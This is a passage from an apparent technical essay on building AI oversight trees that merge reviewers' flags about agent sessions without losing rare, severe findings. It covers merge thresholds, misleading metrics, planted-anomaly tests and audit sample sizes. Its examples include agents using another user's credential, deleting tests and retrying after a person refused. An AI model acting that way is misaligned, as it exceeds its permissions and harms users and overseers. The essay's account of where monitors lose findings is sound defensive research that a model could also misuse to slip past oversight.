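| Mistral-Small-24B | 69.8% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 56.6% | 43.4% | 2.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 22.7% | 40.6% | 0.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11.4% | 89.6% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0% | 4.6% | 80.5% |

Many of these escalations were mistakes. When Mistral followed a lone call to escalate, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. Replacing the final responder with a majority vote cut Mistral's needless escalations from 46% to 15% and raised its overall accuracy from 57% to 68%. These figures exclude cases with no majority.

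But a majority vote always ignores a lone warning. Mistral received 818 lone calls to escalate and correctly followed about 157 of them. The benchmark's accuracy score also weights needless and missed escalations equally, though in an oversight tree a missed case may do far more harm than a false alarm, which may only take up a few minutes of one reader's time.

Unlike the final responder, a node doesn't have to choose between the specialists. It can pass the warning on and add that two other reviewers saw the same evidence and disagreed.

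Experiments in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite bias. In repeated group discussions, the majority tended to prevail, even when the moderator had started out against it. If some models overrate a lone warning and others ignore it, a tree shouldn't let the warning's treatment depend on which model writes the report. An ordinary program can guarantee that every flag above a certain severity appears in the report.

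### List caps and reserved places

Ranking matters much more when a list has a fixed length limit. In CrossProfile, the arrangement of the facts affected the comparison between rarest-first and first-mentioned selection about half as much when the memory could hold 80% of the full list as when it could hold 60%. A longer list is therefore the simplest protection against a bad ranking, if the reader has time for it.

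Organizations set limits because the next step is often expensive. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested whether three language models could find six known security bugs when given the right files. Worker agents submitted candidate bugs, a triage step ranked them, and a validator checked them. With GPT-5.5, triage cost $1.27, while validating 16 candidates cost $23.45. Checking only the top few would have saved much of that, but the researchers validated every candidate, so a poor ranking could not remove a real bug.

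A strict cap would have been risky here. The three models submitted 53 candidates in 54 attempts, and only seven attempts found one of the six known bugs. Most of the other candidates were plausible problems in the right file, which makes them hard to rank below the real ones. In one of the seven, GPT-5.5 had been assigned a different bug in the same file, so a triage step that kept only candidates matching the assignment would have dropped the bug it found.

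Suppose each middle node may send up only three records, and one has 12: ten about common minor problems, the credential flag, and a single flag about a misspelled log message. Sorting by count would drop both singletons (records with only one member). If the node reserves one of its three places for singletons, it can fill that place with the more severe of the two, the credential flag. A minimum group size would do the opposite and exclude both.

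Exceptions inside large groups also need reserved places, because a false merge can put the credential flag in a record with 231 others. A list of ten might keep six places for the highest-ranked records, two for singletons and two for exceptions. It makes sense to fill most of the reserved places by severity, but this fails if the leaf has underrated the flag. Filling one place at random gives every flag a small chance of appearing, about 3% each if there are 30 singletons.

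Every layer has to reserve places for singletons. If ten middle nodes each send up one singleton and the top node has two places for them, at least eight will be dropped unless they qualify on other grounds. The top node should exempt severe flags from the cap, even if this adds about one false alarm per report. It should also describe what it left out, for example "Thirty-one records not shown, highest severity 3", so that a reader can decide whether to ask for the rest.

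### A good and a bad entry

Suppose 94 of the 100 leaves raised the retry flags. A bad top-level entry might read: "Agents retried after permission errors in 232 sessions. Reported by 94 reviewers. Average severity 1.03." Even if every statement were true, the entry would give a reader no reason to open any of the sessions.

A good report gives the credential flag its own entry:

| Finding | Sources | Severity | Status |
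|---|---|---|---|
| One agent apparently retried with a credential from another user's file, and the retry succeeded. Revoke the credential and check what the agent did with it. | 1 session, 1 reviewer | 9 | Suspected; no second reviewer yet |
| Agents skipped a flaky test. | 8 sessions, 8 reviewers | 2 in every flag | Not checked |
| Agents retried with their own credentials after a permission error. | 231 sessions, 94 reviewers | 1 in every flag | Not checked |

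Each entry would link to its members, and a line underneath would show that the three records account for all 240 flags. The severe case comes first even though it has the fewest sources, and the reader knows what to do about it. If the session turns out to be harmless, the reader has only checked one session unnecessarily.

The word "apparently" and the status column are there because summaries tend to drop uncertainty. Ma and colleagues tested this with a chain of AI agents that turned a sales discussion into records and a customer email. Of 146 summaries at the first step, 137 misstated how certain the information was. In a quarter of the 150 runs, the final email misrepresented whether the company had approved a discount or submitted it for approval.

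A status column can also introduce errors. In the same experiment, wrong decision statuses most often first appeared in the customer database's status field. An oversight tree's status field should therefore have separate values for suspected, confirmed and dismissed flags, and record who made the decision.

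## How strict should merging be, and how can its losses be measured?

A node that compares two flags cannot determine with complete certainty whether they report the same problem. Someone has to decide how likely a match must be before the node merges them, based on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that two flags report the same problem. If the node merges them, it makes a false merge with probability 1 − p, at a cost of L. If it keeps them apart, it gives the next reader an unnecessary flag with probability p, at a cost of r. Merging is cheaper on average when

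$$(1-p)\,L < p\,r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{L+r}$$

Suppose losing the credential flag would do as much harm as reading 500 flags unnecessarily. The node should then merge two flags only if a match is more than 500 times as likely as a mismatch, which means p must be above 500/501, or about 99.8%. If 231 merges were all exactly at this threshold, together they would lose about half a finding on average, which would cancel out all the reading they saved.

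L varies a lot between flags, and the threshold varies with it:

| What a false merge would hide | L, in readings | Merge only above |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelled log message | 2 | 66.7% |
| A skipped flaky test | 20 | 95.2% |
| Use of another person's credential | 500 | 99.8% |
| A break-in that is still going on | 10,000 | 99.99% |

These values of L are guesses, and any organization would have to make its own. A node can apply them by taking the more serious of the two flags and treating a blank authorization field as potentially serious.

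Recoverable merges lower L, because a reader who notices a false merge can undo it. If somebody notices in time with probability q, and putting things right costs c, the expected cost of a false merge falls to

$$L' = (1-q)\,L + q\,c$$

With L = 500, q = 90% and c = 5 readings, L′ is 54.5 and the threshold drops to 98.2%. The node can now merge a pair that is 99% likely to match, which it had to keep apart before. But q is the chance that somebody notices the error, and an archive alone does little to raise it. If the reader can only open ten of the 232 members at random, q is about 4% and the threshold stays at 99.8%.

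The formula also needs a real probability, which most systems don't produce. A cosine similarity of 0.83 does not mean an 83% chance of a match. A language model's stated confidence isn't much better. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined debates between AI agents and found that their average final confidence was 93% when the group was right and 89% when it was wrong.

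Small changes to a similarity threshold can also greatly change the number of distinct findings. *One note in three* (2026) examined errors in medical notes written by three AI scribes, programs that draft the record of a consultation. It had 618 verified findings, many of which described the same errors. Grouping them by embedding similarity gave 352 distinct errors at a threshold of 0.80 and 529 at 0.90. A language model that grouped findings if one correction would resolve them all gave about 265. To learn what a score means in its own tree, an organization has to have people label a sample of pairs and count how many match at each score.

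### Link, keep apart or review

A node can mark two flags as a possible match instead of merging them or keeping them separate. Fellegi and Sunter (1969) included this option in their method for record linkage, the task of deciding which records in different files describe the same person. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes the method's three possible results for each pair as link, possibly link and do not link. A clerk reviews the possible links.

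The method compares how often each result occurs among pairs that match and among pairs that don't. It then combines the fields by multiplying these ratios (or, equivalently, adding their logarithms):

$$R = \prod_i \frac{\Pr(\text{result in field } i \mid \text{same problem})}{\Pr(\text{result in field } i \mid \text{different problems})}$$

For the made-up tree, the rates might be:

| Result of the comparison | Among same-problem pairs | Among different-problem pairs | Ratio |
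|---|---|---|---|
| Action agrees | 99% | 5% | 19.8 |
| Type of target agrees | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Authorization agrees | 99% | 9% | 11 |
| Authorization differs | 1% | 91% | 0.011 |

Two ordinary retry flags that agree on all three fields have a ratio of 653. If the node starts from even odds, a match is 653 times as likely as a mismatch. This is above the threshold of 500, so the node links them. An ordinary retry flag and the credential flag have a ratio of 0.65, so a mismatch is more likely and the node keeps them apart. If one flag has a blank authorization field, only the first two rows count and the ratio is 59. That is a 98% chance of a match, which is too high to ignore but not high enough to merge, so the pair goes to review.

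Fellegi and Sunter set their two cut-offs by error rates instead of by how harmful each error is. The user chooses how often the method may link records that don't match and how often it may separate records that do. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that no other rule with those error rates sends fewer pairs to review. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) says that the choice of cut-offs is subjective in practice, and that people usually make it by inspecting pairs or comparing quality scores at different settings.

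Multiplying the ratios assumes that errors in different fields are independent, which is doubtful for flags because a leaf that misreads a session may get both the action and the authorization wrong. The original method also handles each pair separately, so it doesn't prevent chaining.

Review is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than a full reading, because keeping two flags apart gives the next reader at most one extra reading. Suppose an AI reviewer can open both sessions with a tenth of the effort of a person's reading and is always right. With L at 500, review then has the lowest expected loss for any pair between 10% and 99.98% likely to match. Even the two ordinary retries, at 99.85%, would be worth checking. Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range, but in a tree with fast and reliable AI reviewers, most merges should probably go to them.

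### Scores that hide a lost finding

Once a node has merged its flags, the usual way to score the result is to compare it with a correct grouping. Let P be the set of pairs that the node put together and T the set of pairs that belong together. Pairwise precision is the share of the node's pairs that are right, and pairwise recall is the share of the right pairs that it found:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|T\cap P|}{|P|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|T\cap P|}{|T|}$$

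B-cubed scores, which *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) credits to Bagga and Baldwin (1998), start from single flags. For flag i, let P(i) be the group the node put it in and T(i) the group it belongs in. With N flags,

$$B^3\text{ precision}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{|P(i)\cap T(i)|}{|P(i)|},\qquad B^3\text{ recall}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{|P(i)\cap T(i)|}{|T(i)|}$$

Here are three ways to report the 240 flags. One is correct, one merges the credential flag with the retries, and one leaves the retries in ten groups, one from each middle node:

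| Measure | Correct | Credential flag merged | Retries in ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the report | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Pairwise precision | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Pairwise recall | 100% | 100% | 9.7% |
| B-cubed precision | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| B-cubed recall | 100% | 100% | 13.4% |
| Flags removed | 98.8% | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| Problems with their own line | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

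The false merge adds 231 wrong pairs to 26,593 right ones, so pairwise precision barely drops, even though the only serious finding, the credential flag, has disappeared from the list. The report with ten groups is tedious but keeps every finding, yet its pairwise recall is very low. The F1 score, which combines pairwise precision and recall, is 99.6% for the report that hides the credential flag and 17.7% for the one that shows it. Tuning a node on F1 would therefore train it to hide rare findings.

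Large groups dominate pairwise scores. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) notes that 100 records make 4,950 pairs in one group but only 50 pairs in 50 groups of two. It proposes comparing every record with one reference record in its group, so that a misplaced record counts as one error whatever the size of the group. This removes the bias toward large groups, but the false merge is then one error in 238 comparisons, so precision is 99.6%. *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* (2015) similarly notes that a mismatch between two singletons hardly affects pairwise scores.

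Giving every problem equal weight works much better. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* uses a version of B-cubed that does this for the true groups. In the made-up case, precision averages 99.6% over the retry flags, 100% over the skipped tests and 0.4% for the credential flag, so overall precision falls to 66.7%. Another good measure comes from *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation* (2026), which is about telling apart authors who share a name. It counts how many different authors each group mixes together. The same count for flags would show one record that mixes two problems, which somebody could then open.

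The percentage of flags removed is a worse measure than any of these scores, because it rises when the node makes a false merge. In the table, the report without the credential flag has the highest percentage. A node could reach 99.6% by merging all the flags into one line.

The better measures all compare the merged flags with a correct grouping. Nobody has one for 10,000 real sessions, because producing it would require finding every problem in them first. An organization can avoid this difficulty by planting some of the problems itself.

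### A planted-anomaly test

In a planted-anomaly test, the organization adds known problems to the evidence and follows each one up the tree:

1. Choose serious anomalies that closely resemble common harmless flags. For each one, write a harmless twin that differs only in the detail that matters, such as whose credential the agent used.
2. Put at most one anomaly of each kind in a batch. Ten copies would form a group of their own and no longer be rare.
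3. Plant some anomalies in the raw sessions and others as finished flags. The sessions test the whole tree, while the flags test only the merging.
4. Run the tree, saving what every node receives and sends.
5. At each layer, record whether the anomaly is visible (on its own line or named as an exception), reachable (a link leads to the original) or gone.
6. Run the same batch again with merging turned off, and run the harmless twins to count false alarms.
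7. Repeat with different anomalies in different parts of the tree.

The results for four planted sessions might look like this:

| Planted anomaly | Leaf | Middle node | Top node | Top node, merging off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with another user's credential | Visible | Reachable | Reachable | Visible |
| Test deleted instead of skipped | Visible | Visible | Gone | Visible |
| Retry on a payroll database | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
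| Retry after a person had said no | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |

In the first row, the middle node made a false merge. In the second, the top node lost both the text and the link. In the third, the leaf never raised a flag, so a better merge rule would not help. These failures look the same at the top, so telling them apart requires both the run with merging turned off and the record from each layer.

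Several published tests use methods worth borrowing. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, planted one defect per run in a simulated supply chain of six AI agents, spread the defects evenly across five positions, and paired every case with an otherwise identical one that had no defect. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a majority vote of three judge models from different companies to decide whether AI reviewers had found errors planted in scientific papers. Such a vote would suit a tree whose summaries describe the same anomaly in different words.

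The results can then be used to set the strictness. Suppose a loose merge rule gives the top reader 20 lines and loses 10% of the planted anomalies, while a strict one gives 80 lines and loses 1%. If one real report in 20 contains an anomaly of this kind, the strict rule prevents one loss in about 222 reports and adds 60 readings to every report. It is worthwhile only if L is above roughly 13,300 readings, or about 220 hours at a minute each. With L at 500, the loose rule is clearly better. The answer depends just as much on how common the real anomalies are, which a planted test can't show.

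### Published tests with known facts

*KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models keep rare evidence when they shorten a text. In 1,838 of its 4,102 cases, the text covers three or four answers to a question. Several passages support some of the answers, and a single planted sentence supports each of the others. The models were told to cover every supported view, and a case counted as a success only if the shortened text kept them all.

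The best model, Gemma-4-31B, succeeded in 69.9% of these science cases and 65.8% of these policy cases, while GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 60.3% and 22.6%. The score combines the loss of planted sentences with the loss of common points, so it doesn't give a loss rate for rare findings alone. The texts were only about 3,600 tokens long, and the models shortened them roughly 16- to 30-fold, which is less compression than reducing 240 flags to three lines.

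Man and colleagues checked the shortened text directly, because a model can answer a question correctly even when the text has lost the evidence. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, found something similar in an agent that diagnoses planted faults from Linux system traces. The software around the agent cut long results at a fixed length, which damaged a third of them. In a controlled comparison, the agent named the culprit in all 15 runs with the cuts and in 14 of 15 without them. With the cuts, it found the answer by other routes and used 28% more tool calls. If only one route leads to a finding, as with the credential flag, the loss may be impossible to make up.

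Sehgal and colleagues also point out that a log of what the agent received can't show what was lost before it reached the log, so the planted test saves both what each node receives and what it sends. Sehgal and colleagues propose recording for every run whether the key evidence is visible and whether the agent could recover it elsewhere, which is close to the three states used here.

The closest test to a multi-layer tree follows facts through a discussion. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, split the important facts about an issue among AI agents, let them talk for three rounds, and checked after each round which facts any agent still mentioned. These are the results for news topics when the agents could communicate only along the branches of a tree:

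| Model | Kept after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67.8% | 39.1% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 3 | 87.7% | 73.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 93.1% | 81.5% | 70.2% |

When every agent could read all the others, the losses were only slightly smaller, and GPT-4.1 still lost 67.8% of the facts. But these agents were debating a yes-or-no question from assigned positions, not reporting findings to a node above. A middle node told to account for every flag should lose fewer of them.

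*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) measured retention at a single step and multiplied it across layers, estimating that two layers keep 57.1% of what a single agent keeps and four keep 18.6%. This estimate assumes that every layer retains the same share. A test with planted findings would measure each layer's retention directly.

*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, checks every reported flaw against the paper without telling the checking model how many reviewers reported it. The check kept 50 of the 53 expert-confirmed critical flaws that only one reviewer had raised (94%), compared with 93% of flaws raised by several reviewers. This tests filtering rather than merging, but it suggests that a flaw raised by one reviewer can be kept as reliably as one raised by several if the checking model doesn't know how many reviewers raised it.

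Researchers can also study naturally rare findings instead of planting them, but it is then harder to separate the reasons why models miss them. In *Gavel* (2026), models that summarized long legal cases did worst on rare items such as settlements, which appeared in eight of 100 cases. Those items also tended to come near the end of the documents, so position may explain part of the difference.

These studies show that language models lose known facts when they shorten or discuss a text. They also provide most of what a direct test would need, but none of them planted flags in a tree of reviewers and then merged them, so they give no loss rate for merging flags.

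### How many kinds of anomaly to plant

The planted anomalies have to cover the kinds of problem that could really occur, and a small pilot can make a list of kinds look complete when it isn't. Pitre and colleagues sorted 3,211 failed debates between AI agents into six broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 fine labels. They then drew random samples to find out how many debates one would have to read to meet every label:

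| Debates sampled | Broad and narrower categories found | Fine labels found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 80.8% |
| 200 | 100% | 91.9% |
| 500 | 100% | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 99.2% |

Someone who stopped when no new categories appeared would have stopped at 50 debates, with about five of the 26 fine labels missing. The label for agents that misread a tool's output was one of the slowest to appear. It applied to only 14 debates, so a sample of 50 has about a 20% chance of including one of them. Another slow label, "false equivalence between distinct answers", describes a false merge, in which a group treats two different answers as the same. It applied to 55 of the 3,211 debates.

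The last step to 100% means little, because the researchers derived the labels from these same debates. When people described failures in their own words, 6.6% of the errors fit no fine label. The method also merged similar descriptions before it formed the labels, so a failure that happened once had little chance of getting its own label.

The problem is worse for the made-up tree. The broad category "retried after a permission error" would turn up in almost any pilot, but a pilot covering 2,000 of the 10,000 sessions would have only a 20% chance of including the one with the borrowed credential. People who know the systems should therefore add anomalies that no pilot has found, for example by considering the worst value each protected field could have.

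### Auditing accepted merges

A planted test covers only the anomalies that somebody thought of. To find real mistakes, a reviewer can audit a random sample of accepted merges and decide whether the flags in each one belong together. Galea Curmi and Wilde instead audited self-rejected reports, looking for correct findings that models had dismissed.

An audit that finds nothing wrong still leaves room for a fair number of mistakes. If the true rate of false merges is f, the chance of drawing n merges without finding one is (1 − f)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

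$$f_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Merges checked, none wrong | The rate could still be as high as | In 231 merges |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% | 27 |
| 60 | 4.87% | 11 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 7 |
| 299 | 1.00% | 2 |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.5 |

So a clean audit of 100 merges, like the one in MEMOIR, is compatible with about seven losses in 231. *One note in three* audited 24 merges (the row for 24) and found none wrong and two borderline. That is a good sign, but it can't rule out an error rate of one in nine.

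To confirm that merges meet the 99.8% threshold, an auditor would need to check about 1,500 merges and find no mistakes. At the 98.2% threshold for recoverable merges, 165 would be enough. Making merges easier to notice and undo therefore also makes the audit practical.

The limit depends on how the auditor judges each merge. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines aviation accident records from many countries. Its audit checked 60 of the 3,441 merged pairs and found no mistakes. For 53 of the 60, however, the audit relied on matching aircraft registrations and dates, which the merge rule already uses. Only seven checks used other evidence. If two databases had copied the same error, the audit would have counted the pair as a correct merge. Similarly, an auditor of flags who compares only the authorization fields will approve a wrong merge if a leaf recorded the other user's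 credential as the agent's own, so the auditor has to open the session.

Random sampling is also a slow way to find a single bad merge. If the credential flag is the only wrong member among 232, a random audit of 100 members misses it 57% of the time. It makes sense to add a separate sample of suspicious members, such as those with a high severity rating or unusual wording, and to exclude that sample when calculating the error rate.

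Arslan's experiment suggests that auditors should form their own view before they learn the node's. In his simulated supply chain, an AI auditor had to work out where a defect had entered. When no agent had suggested the right place, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time from the agents' reports and 60.3% from the original documents. Deleting the clause that gave the agent's suspected origin from the reports raised the 4.1% to 45.2%. These figures are for agents running on GPT-4.1 mini, and the effect was smaller with Claude Haiku 4.5.

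Deleting the clause also lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7% when the agents had suggested the right place. That loss is probably acceptable for an auditor whose job is to catch the node's mistakes. The auditor could read the members and their sessions first, decide which belong together, and only then look at the name the node gave the group.
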